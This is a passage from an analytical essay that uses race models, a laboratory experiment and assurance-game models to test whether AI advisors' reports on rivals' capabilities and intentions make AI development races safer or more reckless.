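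## What race models say about knowing a rival's capabilities

A leader who reads that entry learns roughly how much computing power the rival has, but very little about how the rival would use it. According to Premise 3, the leader will then take more risks. This prediction comes from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, first circulated in 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Other researchers have since relaxed some of its assumptions, and the prediction turns out to depend heavily on whether a small lead is enough to win and how much the teams dread losing to each other.

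### Safety when teams know nothing, something and everything

In the model, *n* teams compete, and each one's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, where *s* is its safety level. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, it becomes slightly more likely to win, but also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. In equilibrium, the gain and the loss are equal.

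Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, and the chance of that is ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, while a rival's victory at the same safety level is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*. The gain from the cut is therefore ε × *es*/μ. The loss is ε/*n*, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and that victory is now riskier by ε. Setting the two equal gives

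*s* = μ ÷ (*en*)

If the result is above 1, teams choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the case where teams don't know their own capability, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but no one else's. With two teams, the stronger one always wins in equilibrium, so a team at *x* wins with probability *x*/μ, and the cut costs it ε × *x*/μ. The gain is larger than before. Stronger teams choose higher safety levels, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do, and a small cut overtakes more possible rivals. If safety rises by *k* for each point of capability, the gain is ε × *es* ÷ ((1 − *k*)μ). Equating the two and putting *s* = *kx* gives *ek* = 1 − *k*, and so

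*s* = *x* ÷ (1 + *e*)

or, for *n* teams, *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1). A strong team can afford to be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team's best hope is to gamble.

Finally, suppose that every team knows every capability. Call the gap between the top two teams Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will stay behind as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that *s* can be at most Δ/*e*. The leader picks the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up behind:

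*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

If two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the gap between them is 0.2. At an enmity of 1, the leading team can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5 it can maintain 0.4, and at 0.2 or below it can be completely safe.

To get the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's risk, 1 − *s*, over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With two teams, the results are:

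| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(2*e*) | 1 − μ/(2*e*), or 0 if μ is at least 2*e* |
| Only their own | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)) if μ is below 1 + *e*, otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(3*e*) if μ is below *e*, otherwise *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) |

At *e* = 1 and μ = 2, teams that know neither side's capability choose full safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 2² ÷ (3 × 2²), or 33%. If each knows both capabilities, it is 1/2 − 1/12, or 42%. The risk rises with each piece of knowledge, consistent with premise 3.

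At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, teams that know nothing run a 50% risk. The risk is 78% if they know only their own capability, but 67% if they know both. Here, learning about the rival makes the race safer. Two more cases show that this isn't a freak result:

| What teams know | *e* = 1, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | *e* = 0.1, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
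| Only their own | 33% | 78% | 19% | 10% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 5% |

In this model, a race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, which is why Armstrong and colleagues call extra information a hazard. But any leader knows something about their own programme. Reports on a rival therefore take a leader from knowing one capability to knowing two, which can raise or lower the danger.

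### Close rivals and distant ones

In two example pairs of teams, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2, so a team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability.

Suppose both teams have a capability of 1.9. If neither knows the other's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.95, and the chance of disaster is 5%. If they learn that they are equally capable, neither has a lead that allows for any safety, so disaster is certain. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2. If neither team knows the other's capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If it learns that it leads by one point, it can choose full safety, which reduces the risk to zero.

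Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what it reveals. The overall effect depends on how often each case arises. When each team knows only its own capability, the race is dangerous only if the winner is weak, and so every team is weak. With two teams and a high ceiling on capability, μ, doubling μ makes this a quarter as likely. When capabilities are public, the race is dangerous if the top two teams are close, and doubling μ makes that only half as likely. So as capability comes to matter more than corner-cutting, the race becomes safe faster when capabilities are private than when they are public.

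In the two-team formulas, making both capabilities public never raises the chance of disaster by more than 15 percentage points. The increase is that large only at full enmity with μ at about 3.3, where the risk rises from 12% to 27%. Public knowledge can lower the risk by much more. At an enmity of 0.1 and μ = 0.5, teams that know only their own capability run a 70% risk, because a weak team that expects its rival to cut corners gains little from being careful alone. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 19%.

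Adding teams strengthens the case for premise 3. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly under private knowledge, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak. Under public knowledge, it raises the risk from 12% to 27%, because the best two of five are likely to be close in capability.

### Why no team stays ignorant alone

Even if everyone is safest when no team knows anything, a team gains nothing by being the only one that refuses to learn its own capability. A team that knows its capability can always act as if it didn't, so the knowledge can't hurt it as long as its rivals don't change their behaviour.

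Suppose again that there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. When neither knows either team's capability, both choose full safety, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. Now suppose one team secretly learns its own capability, *x*, while the other still chooses full safety. If *x* is above 1, the informed team stays fully safe. If *x* is below 1, its best choice is a safety level of (*x* + 1)/2, which gives up some safety for a better chance of winning. Averaged over all values of *x*, the informed team's payoff rises to 0.52, the other team's falls to 0.44, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 4%.

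Each team has a reason to learn more, and when all of them do, the risk is 33%. As in the race itself, each team's pursuit of an advantage makes everyone less safe. A leader who rejected an AI advisor's reports on the rival would give up an advantage without giving the rival any reason to be careful. Staying ignorant might help if the rival could see that the leader hadn't looked and relaxed as a result, but the leader could hardly prove that.

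### When luck decides part of the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it leads by a thousandth of a point. Research rarely works like that. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model to a race between two states whose scores only affect the odds. If the scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

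exp(*mk*₁) ÷ (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is *decisiveness*, which measures how reliably a small lead wins the race. At *m* = 0 the result is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader wins for certain, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck makes corner-cutting less tempting because each cut buys fewer extra victories. This is easiest to see for two equal states that know they are equal. Each wins half the time, and a cut of ε raises its chance of winning by ε*m*/4. Balancing the gain, ε*m*/4 × *es*, against the loss, ε/2, gives

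*s* = 2 ÷ (*me*)

At an enmity of 0.9, equally capable states choose full safety if *m* is 2, a safety level of 0.37 if *m* is 6, and 0.11 if *m* is 20. Learning that a rival is equally capable is therefore harmless when luck plays a large part in the race, but very dangerous when it plays a small one.

If the same two states are one point apart at *m* = 6, the leader in the model chooses full safety and the laggard chooses a safety level of 0.3. The laggard still wins about 15% of the time, and the chance of disaster is about 10%, compared with 63% when the states are level. Information therefore still has both effects when luck matters, but the danger from discovering a close rival grows quickly with *m*.

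In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer on average than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6, and riskier above that. Close rivals that can see each other's capabilities become much more careful as decisiveness falls and luck matters more. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, and the weak ones keep taking risks because they can't tell whether they are far behind.

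They associate low decisiveness with early research, when scientists are still searching widely for an idea that works, and high decisiveness with improving an existing technology. By that reasoning, AI could fit either case. Training a larger version of a model that already works is fairly predictable, so a lead in computing power might win reliably. If powerful AI instead needs a new idea, the side with fewer chips could well find it first.

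An AI advisor could affect decisiveness as well as knowledge of the rival. In the model, decisiveness (*m*) depends on how uncertain research looks to the people doing it. An advisor that accurately forecast what another 100,000 chips would achieve would make the race more predictable, and so make a leader more willing to cut safety for a small gain. An overconfident advisor could have the same effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that believing hype about rapid, certain progress may raise the risk unnecessarily.

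They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology can cause one too, some of the benefit of each state's caution goes to its rival. In their simulations, both states then cut safety further and the danger rises, whatever the states know about each other, so this result isn't an argument for or against telling leaders about their rivals.

### Checking the threshold

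When decisiveness is unlimited, the two-team formulas give an exact condition for public knowledge to be riskier than private knowledge. If μ is at least 1 + *e*, the condition is

*e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) > (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²)

Multiplying by 3μ² and dividing by 3*e* gives

μ > ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²) ÷ (3*e*)

The August 2023 manuscript by Emery-Xu and colleagues has (1 + *e*)³ in place of (1 + *e*)², apparently by mistake. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge becomes riskier than private knowledge above μ = 1.67 in the squared version and above μ = 2.42 in the cubed version. At μ = 2, the risk is 23% under public knowledge and 19% under private knowledge, which matches the squared version.

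The threshold rises quickly as enmity falls. At an enmity of 0.2, μ has to be above 2.5 before public knowledge becomes riskier, and at 0.1 it has to be above 4. Above an enmity of about 0.62, public knowledge is riskier whenever μ is at least 1 + *e*, so the threshold is below 1 + *e*, where the other formula for private knowledge applies. The threshold is 1.44 at an enmity of 0.9 and 1 at full enmity.

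Emery-Xu and colleagues also used 1.44 in their simulation. With those settings and unlimited decisiveness, the chance of disaster is 49.5% under either kind of knowledge. Their result is therefore a borderline case: the extra danger from public knowledge appears at *m* = 6 but must disappear again as *m* becomes very large. The crossing point of 6 applies only to these settings. A reader needs to know *m*, μ and *e* together to tell whether premise 3 holds in a particular race.

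### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

In these models, learning that the rival is far away is good news. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes a race in which it can be bad news.

In the model, two states race over many rounds. Each has a level of knowledge (1, 2 or 3) that both can see, and each has some chance of moving up a level in every round. In each round, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. Deploying the most powerful version it knows how to build is riskier than deploying a weaker one, because the state understands the weaker one better. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

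In one numerical example, deploying a technology at the limit of one's knowledge causes a disaster 11% of the time, and deploying one level below the limit does so 1% of the time. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. The laggard can use a level 1 technology only at an 11% risk. If it catches up to level 2, that risk falls to 1%.

Whether the laggard gambles depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that its level 1 technology would settle the race, by victory or disaster. If this product is high, the laggard deploys immediately, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. If the product is moderate, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If the product is at most 2%, twice the smaller risk, neither state deploys anything until it has mastered the technology. For example, if a level 1 technology has a 15% chance of settling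 the race, both states wait as long as enmity is below about 0.13.

In the earlier model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader more than *e* ahead can be perfectly safe and still win, so the laggard has no chance. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a laggard always has some chance of winning in the current round, and it knows that waiting might cost it the race. An advisor who reports that a rival is a year behind should therefore also say whether the rival could win with what it already has.

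Both states in the model always see each other's level, so it compares races where one state leads with races where they are tied. It doesn't show how a race changes when states can't see each other's level. Stafford and colleagues also concentrate on the equilibrium with the lowest risk, which real states may not find.

In race models, openness between rivals also carries a risk. A laggard that was too weak to be dangerous may learn enough from seeing into a rival's programme to become dangerous. Not every way of estimating a rival's capability carries this risk. Counting cooling units from satellite images teaches a laggard nothing about building AI, but stealing training methods would both reveal the leader's capability and reduce its lead. If the race then became more dangerous, the effect of copying would be wrongly attributed to premise 3.

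### A race in the laboratory

People may not behave like the players in a mathematical model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people do behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338, most of whom had completed the whole experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race.

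In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe paid 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

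At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

This race is as decisive as the one Armstrong and colleagues described, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. Suppose two players choose Safe for nine rounds. Each earns 9 units plus half the prize, or 59 units. If one of them had chosen Unsafe once, that player would have won outright with 110.4 units, barring a setback. Even in the 90% group, the chance of a setback would have been only 10%, so the expected payoff would have been about 99 units.

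From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data supported neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions, which were that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. In a model that included both players' previous choices and their positions in the race, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind leads people to take risks, is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead multiplied a player's odds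 of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74, so trailing players took more risks. The p-value was 0.048, meaning a pattern at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time if position had no effect. When the researchers left out players' first-round choices, the p-value rose to 0.113.

The same estimates show the opposite pattern for players who had just chosen Unsafe, who chose it slightly more often when they were further ahead. So the experiment supports a narrower claim, that a cautious player who is falling behind may stop being cautious.

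It provides even less direct evidence on premise 3, because every player could see the opponent's last choice, payoff, risk and progress. To test whether knowledge of a rival makes people reckless, researchers would have to hide the rival's progress from some pairs and compare them with the others. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the models hurts everyone. The players were strangers competing for small sums over about nine rounds, and the patterns in their choices came from exploratory analysis, which Fernández Domingos and Han say doesn't establish causes.

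Even so, the copying matters for AI advisors. An advisor that reports a rival's unsafe choices, such as releasing a poorly tested model, is reporting conduct, not capability. In the experiment, recklessness was linked much more strongly to that kind of news than to the players' positions.

### Where premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is most plausible when several hostile rivals are close together and a small lead is likely to win. An advisor that reports a near tie then gives its leader a reason to cut back on safety, and the rival's advisor does the same. There are several leading AI companies, and they are fairly close together, but it is much less certain that a lead of a few months would decide the race.

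Knowing a rival's capabilities makes racers more reckless when the race is close, bitter and predictable. It does not when luck plays a large part, when losing to the rival would be tolerable, or when a racer learns that the rival is too far behind to catch up. These exceptions are not rare. In the two-team model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge at every level of enmity below 1 if the ceiling on capability is low enough, even when the better-placed team always wins.

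An advisor's estimates are also less certain than the perfect information in these models. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information as a possible refinement but don't develop it. If an advisor can place the rival only somewhere between half a year behind and level, a leader can't know that one small cut in safety will be enough to stay ahead. This may soften the response to a close race, much as luck does. It may also take away the security of a clear lead, since the leader has to allow for the rival being level.

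Information is also fixed from the start in these models. No state decides what to reveal, spies on its rival or signs an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when agreements are possible, states can sometimes use what they learn to make their own restraint depend on their rival's. Knowledge that makes a race more dangerous without an agreement could help states keep to an agreement if they have one.

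The largest simplification in these models is that they all treat enmity as known, so a team that learns its rival's capability can work out exactly how safe it can be without being overtaken. Under the formula Δ ÷ *e*, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can be completely safe if the runner-up's enmity is 0.2 or below, but runs an 80% risk of disaster if it is 1. Only the runner-up's enmity matters here, because the leader is working out how far the runner-up would go to overtake it. A leader who knows the exact gap but not the rival's enmity could therefore still choose anything from complete safety to a very high risk of disaster.

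## What knowing a rival's intentions changes

In the assurance game, two leaders each choose whether to hold back or race, and neither is sure whether the other is benign or hostile. Unlike the race models, the game doesn't assume that leaders know how badly a rival wants to win, though it simplifies nearly everything else. It is therefore a suitable test of premise 4, the claim that knowing a rival's intentions reassures a leader, at least when the rival would be willing to hold back.

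### The assurance game

The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which he likes less, but then the others get nothing. The political scientist Robert Jervis used the story in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain how states that are all content with the status quo can still arm against each other. The *security dilemma* is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe.

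For a benign leader, the outcomes might have these values:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Leader races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is best for both sides, and holding back alone is worst. If the leader thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, which means that

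*p* ≥ 2/3

A leader who puts the chance at 60% will race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and holding back has one of 2.4. If the rival is also benign and reasons the same way, both race and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 4 if both had held back.

Leaders can also miss the best outcome because nobody mentions it. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the Persian border with Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither would. An honest AI advisor could correct that kind of mistake without knowing anything about the rival.

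The two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. If holding back against a racer were worth 1 instead of 0, a leader would need to be only 50% confident that the rival would hold back. If it were worth −2, the leader would need to be 80% confident. Jervis thinks fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe, so the two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the bomb.

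### What an advisor's report changes

Suppose that an advisor reports either "benign" or "hostile", and is equally likely to be right about both kinds of rival. Suppose also, for now, that a benign rival always holds back. If the leader starts with a 0.60 belief that the rival is benign and the advisor is right 60% of the time, a "benign" report raises the belief to

(0.60 × 0.60) ÷ (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40) = 0.69

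This belief is above two-thirds, so the leader holds back instead of racing. If the advisor is right only 55% of the time, the same report raises the belief to 0.65 and the leader still races. The advisor has to be right at least about 57% of the time to change the leader's decision.

That standard is low because a leader who starts close to the threshold needs little evidence to cross it. A leader who starts at 0.30 would need an advisor that is right about 82% of the time.

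Better information can also start a race. Suppose the leader begins with a belief of 0.80, and so would hold back without any advice. An advisor that is right 80% of the time reports that the rival is hostile. The belief falls to

(0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80) = 0.50

and the leader races. Imagine 100 such leaders, 80 of whom face a benign rival. The advisor will wrongly call 16 of the benign rivals hostile, and will correctly say the same of 16 of the 20 hostile ones. Half of its warnings are therefore false, and each false one starts a race with a rival that was ready to hold back.

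The leader is still better off with the advisor. Following the reports is worth 3.36 on average, compared with 3.2 for holding back every time, because the true warnings prevent some very bad outcomes. But mutual restraint now happens in 64 cases out of 100 instead of 80. Each leader has good reason to want an advisor like this, even though it makes races more common.

For a trusting leader, a moderately accurate advisor is more likely to cause a needless race than either a poor one or an excellent one. If the advisor is right less than two-thirds of the time, its warnings aren't convincing enough to change the leader's mind. Just above two-thirds, the leader acts on every warning and races against about a third of benign rivals. At 95% accuracy, the leader races against a twentieth of them.

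### Why reassurance can't be the average result

Information about intentions can't be expected to make leaders more trusting on average. If a leader expected the next report to raise their belief that the rival is benign, they should already have raised it. Suppose the leader who starts at 0.60 has an advisor who is right 80% of the time. They will receive a "benign" report 56% of the time, which raises the belief to 0.86, and a "hostile" report 44% of the time, which lowers it to 0.27. Weighted by how often each report occurs, the average belief is still 0.60.

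The leader's average belief does change once we know which kind of rival the leader faces. With the same advisor, it is 0.74 if the rival is benign and 0.39 if the rival is hostile. So premise 4 needs its qualification that the rival is benign.

Choices can still shift in one direction, because a leader changes course only when the belief crosses two-thirds. A leader who starts below that threshold was going to race, so a report can only move them towards restraint. The reverse is true for a leader who starts above it. Advisors that can read intentions would therefore do most good among suspicious leaders. These leaders may also be the hardest to convince, since Kertzer and colleagues found in surveys that costly signals mainly persuaded the people who needed reassurance least.

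### The rival has to trust the leader too

A benign rival holds back only if it expects the leader to do so. Suppose an advisor is 90% sure that the rival is benign, but thinks there is only a 70% chance that a benign rival would trust the leader enough to hold back. The chance that the rival holds back is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, and the leader should race. Even certainty that the rival is benign would raise that chance to only 70%.

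The problem is worse when each side learns about the other in private. Suppose two benign leaders are each 60% sure that the other is benign, and each has an advisor who is right 60% of the time. Each knows the other has an advisor but can't see the report. A leader who is told "benign" becomes 69% sure that the rival is benign. But a benign rival will hold back only if its own advisor also reported "benign", which has a 60% chance. The leader therefore puts the chance of restraint at 0.69 × 0.60, or about 42%, so both leaders race even if both reports were favourable. Private reports would produce restraint only if the advisors were right about 79% of the time, compared with 57% for public reports.

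If both sides could see both reports, advisors that were right 60% of the time would be good enough again, because each leader would know that the other had received the same encouragement. Evidence that is too weak when each leader is briefed in secret can therefore be enough when they are briefed together.

Jervis describes a related failure, in which leaders don't realise how they look to other states. A state that thinks everyone can see that its weapons are for defence will treat any objection to them as a sign of aggression. When the US Senate considered the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, suggested that only a state with a guilty conscience would think the treaty was aimed at it. But by the 1970s, most American decision makers accepted that the Soviet Union might really fear an American attack.

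An AI advisor could help here without knowing the rival's secret plans. It could tell an American leader how a new data centre or an unexplained delay in publishing safety results would look from Beijing. But Jervis also warns against applying the lesson too widely. In the 1930s, British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War.

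### How a small doubt can spread

In the assurance game above, a leader who is 99% sure that the rival is benign has little to fear. But Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that an arms race can be certain even when each side has only a 1% chance of being hostile. Their result differs because players in their model can be benign to different degrees.

In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. A player who doesn't build while the other does loses *d*. A player who builds alone gains μ. Building costs *c*, which each player knows only for itself. The cost need not be money. It can also reflect a leader's conscience, domestic politics or other goals, so it is partly a measure of intention. A player with *c* below μ builds whatever the other does, and is therefore hostile. Any other player builds if

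*c* ≤ (1 − *q*)μ + *qd*

where *q* is the chance that the other player builds. The numbers in the table above correspond to *c* = 2, μ = 1 and *d* = 4, and the rule then says to build if *q* is at least 1/3, which is the same threshold as before.

Now let *d* be 4 and μ only 0.03, and let *c* be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 3. Only 1% of players are hostile, but a player with a cost of 0.06 should build too, because a 1% chance of losing 4 is enough to justify it. Counting such players, 2.3% will build. That makes building worthwhile for players with slightly higher costs, so the share rises to 4.1%, then 6.4%, and after a dozen steps everyone builds, although they would all have preferred that nobody did.

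In Baliga and Sjöström's model, this contagion spreads to every player if, for every cost *c*, the share of players with costs below *c* is at least *c*/*d*. If low-cost players are rare enough, the condition fails and the contagion can stop. The model also assumes that the two players' costs are unrelated and that even the most reluctant player would rather build than be the only one without the weapon.

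This result supports premise 4 more strongly than the simple game does, because the race comes entirely from uncertainty about what the other side wants. Suppose advisors could establish that both players' costs were 99% likely to be between 1.9 and 2.1. A player in that range would build only if the chance of the other building were nearly 50%, so the remaining 1% of doubt would not be enough to make it build. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that contagion can't occur if even one side's preferences are *common knowledge*, meaning that both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. A leader could therefore calm a race by making its own preferences clearer to the rival, even without learning anything new about the rival.

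Certainty about a rival's preferences makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even if both sides know each other's preferences, both will build if each expects the other to.

### What friendly and hostile words reveal

Baliga and Sjöström found that messages can carry information even though sending them has no direct effect on payoffs and every player has a reason to claim to be peaceful, since each wants the other to stay unarmed. In the outcome they construct, each player sends a message, either "Dove" or "Hawk", and then decides whether to build weapons.

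Very tough players, including all the hostile ones, say "Dove" because they want the other side to stay unarmed while they build. Normal players, who have little wish to build, also say "Dove". Players in between say "Hawk". They are willing to hold back but care most about not being unarmed when the other side builds, and saying "Hawk" removes any doubt about what the other side will do. If both players say "Hawk", both hold back, since each has shown that it is not hostile. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", the normal players hold back and the very tough ones build.

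If hostile players are rare enough, the chance that anyone builds falls from certainty to almost zero. But a normal player sometimes trusts a very tough one and loses *d*. Baliga and Sjöström show that any successful exchange of messages in their model must carry this risk, because a hostile player will never identify itself.

An advisor that judged rivals by how friendly their speeches sounded would therefore misjudge them in this game. Both the safest and the most dangerous rivals say "Dove", while rivals that would be willing to make a deal say "Hawk". Baliga and Sjöström compare the very tough player to Hitler, who never intended to respect the 1935 naval agreement with Britain. They compare the player who says "Hawk" to Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

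Baliga and Sjöström chose these historical comparisons to illustrate the model, not to test it. The outcome also requires both sides to understand the messages the same way. There is always another outcome in which each side ignores what the other says.

### Whether better information makes needless races rare

Andrew Kydd turned Jervis's argument into a formal model with greedy states and states that only want security. Security-seeking states may arm because they mistrust each other, but Kydd concluded that the resulting "tragic" conflicts are probably a small share of the conflicts we see, and that better information makes them rarer. This gives some reason to hope that AI advisors will help. The calculations above also support that hope if the advisor is accurate enough, since a 95% accurate advisor raises a quarter as many false alarms as an 80% accurate one.

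Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, object that Kydd's conclusion comes from a model in which the states meet only once. They distinguish *mistrust* (doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities) from *misperception* (seeing a rival's action wrongly) and *misunderstanding* (not knowing how the rival saw one's own action). If one side holds back but the other wrongly thinks it has raced, the second side retaliates. The first side, unaware of the mistake, sees an unprovoked attack and responds in kind.

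In the repeated game that Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse, rivals eventually return to cooperation if both can see when a signal has gone wrong, but they can become permanently trapped in conflict if each side's errors are private. In a model of this kind, benign rivals may have a substantial chance of conflict even when the chance of any single misperception is close to zero.

Their real example is the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Most Americans thought it was consistent with existing policy, while China regarded it as a serious escalation. In an AI race, an American company might release a new model for commercial reasons, and a Chinese advisor might report it as a government-backed sprint. An American advisor could be right about China's long-term aims and still be baffled by its response. To explain the response, the American advisor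 would need to know what the Chinese advisor had reported.

### When doubts about intentions hide capabilities

Knowledge of capabilities and knowledge of intentions also affect each other. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a large armed power facing a small state that may secretly be developing advanced weapons. Inspectors can establish without error whether the small state has the weapons, but not whether it is "normal" or "crazy". A crazy state might, for example, share the weapons with terrorists.

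The large power may be one of three types. A dove doesn't attack, a hawk wants to attack even if the small state is armed, and an opportunist attacks if it learns that the small state is unarmed. If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed state is exposed to attack by opportunists, so both normal and crazy small states try to get weapons. Without inspections, doubt about whether the small state is armed deters some opportunists, so a normal state has less need for real weapons and may not try to build them.

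The large power's benefit from ambiguity depends on the cost of the weapons. If they are so expensive that a normal state wouldn't build them even under inspection, the large power gains nothing from it. Baliga and Sjöström concentrate on cheaper weapons. Towards the expensive end of that range, secrecy discourages enough building to make every kind of large power better off. When the weapons are cheaper still, some opportunists would rather know what the small state has. Secrecy also has a drawback for the small state, because some opportunists will attack it by mistake when it is armed.

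In this model, a small armed state may hide its weapons, even though showing them could deter an attack, because it fears that the large power would conclude it was crazy and attack. If the large power were less afraid of weapons in the hands of a crazy state, the small state would always disclose its weapons. The small state therefore keeps its capability secret because the large power is uncertain about its intentions. Better evidence of benign intentions could lead to more openness about capabilities. A benign government with an unexpectedly strong AI system might have the same reason to hide it.

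The model applies only loosely to AI. It concerns an attack by an armed side on a rival that either has the weapon or doesn't, whereas AI rivals both have programmes that improve gradually. It also assumes perfect inspectors, which nobody has for AI.

### When racing pays whatever the rival intends

All of these hopes depend on leaders preferring to hold back if the other side does. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 3.5 instead of the 3 in the table, a leader needs to be 80% sure of the rival's restraint before holding back. At 3.9, the leader needs to be about 95% sure. Above 4, a leader would race even if certain of the rival's restraint, and the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*.

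At a value of 5, for example, a leader who races gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races, so even a perfectly accurate report on the rival can't change the choice. If both leaders have these payoffs, both are hostile in the sense used here, and their advisors will correctly confirm what each side feared. Baliga and Sjöström likewise note that talking before the decision is useful in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

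Which game an AI race resembles depends on what leaders believe about the technology. The decisive strategic advantage that Patell and Guest discuss would make racing alone very attractive, but the risk of an accident makes it less so. If a leader values a safe solo victory at 5 but thinks that racing alone has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster worth 0, racing alone is worth 3.5. That turns the prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game, in which an 80% belief in the rival's restraint is enough to justify holding back. An advisor that convinced both leaders of the danger could therefore make information about intentions useful when it previously would not have changed their choices.

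Jervis points to repetition as another way out. If two states play a prisoner's dilemma indefinitely, each may hold back because it expects the other to stop cooperating if it doesn't. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, a leader who races gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round if the rival permanently stops cooperating. This threat deters a leader only if they expect later rounds, and a leader who thinks the winner of an AI race will end the competition for good may not.

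## What capability discoveries did to past races and to the AI race

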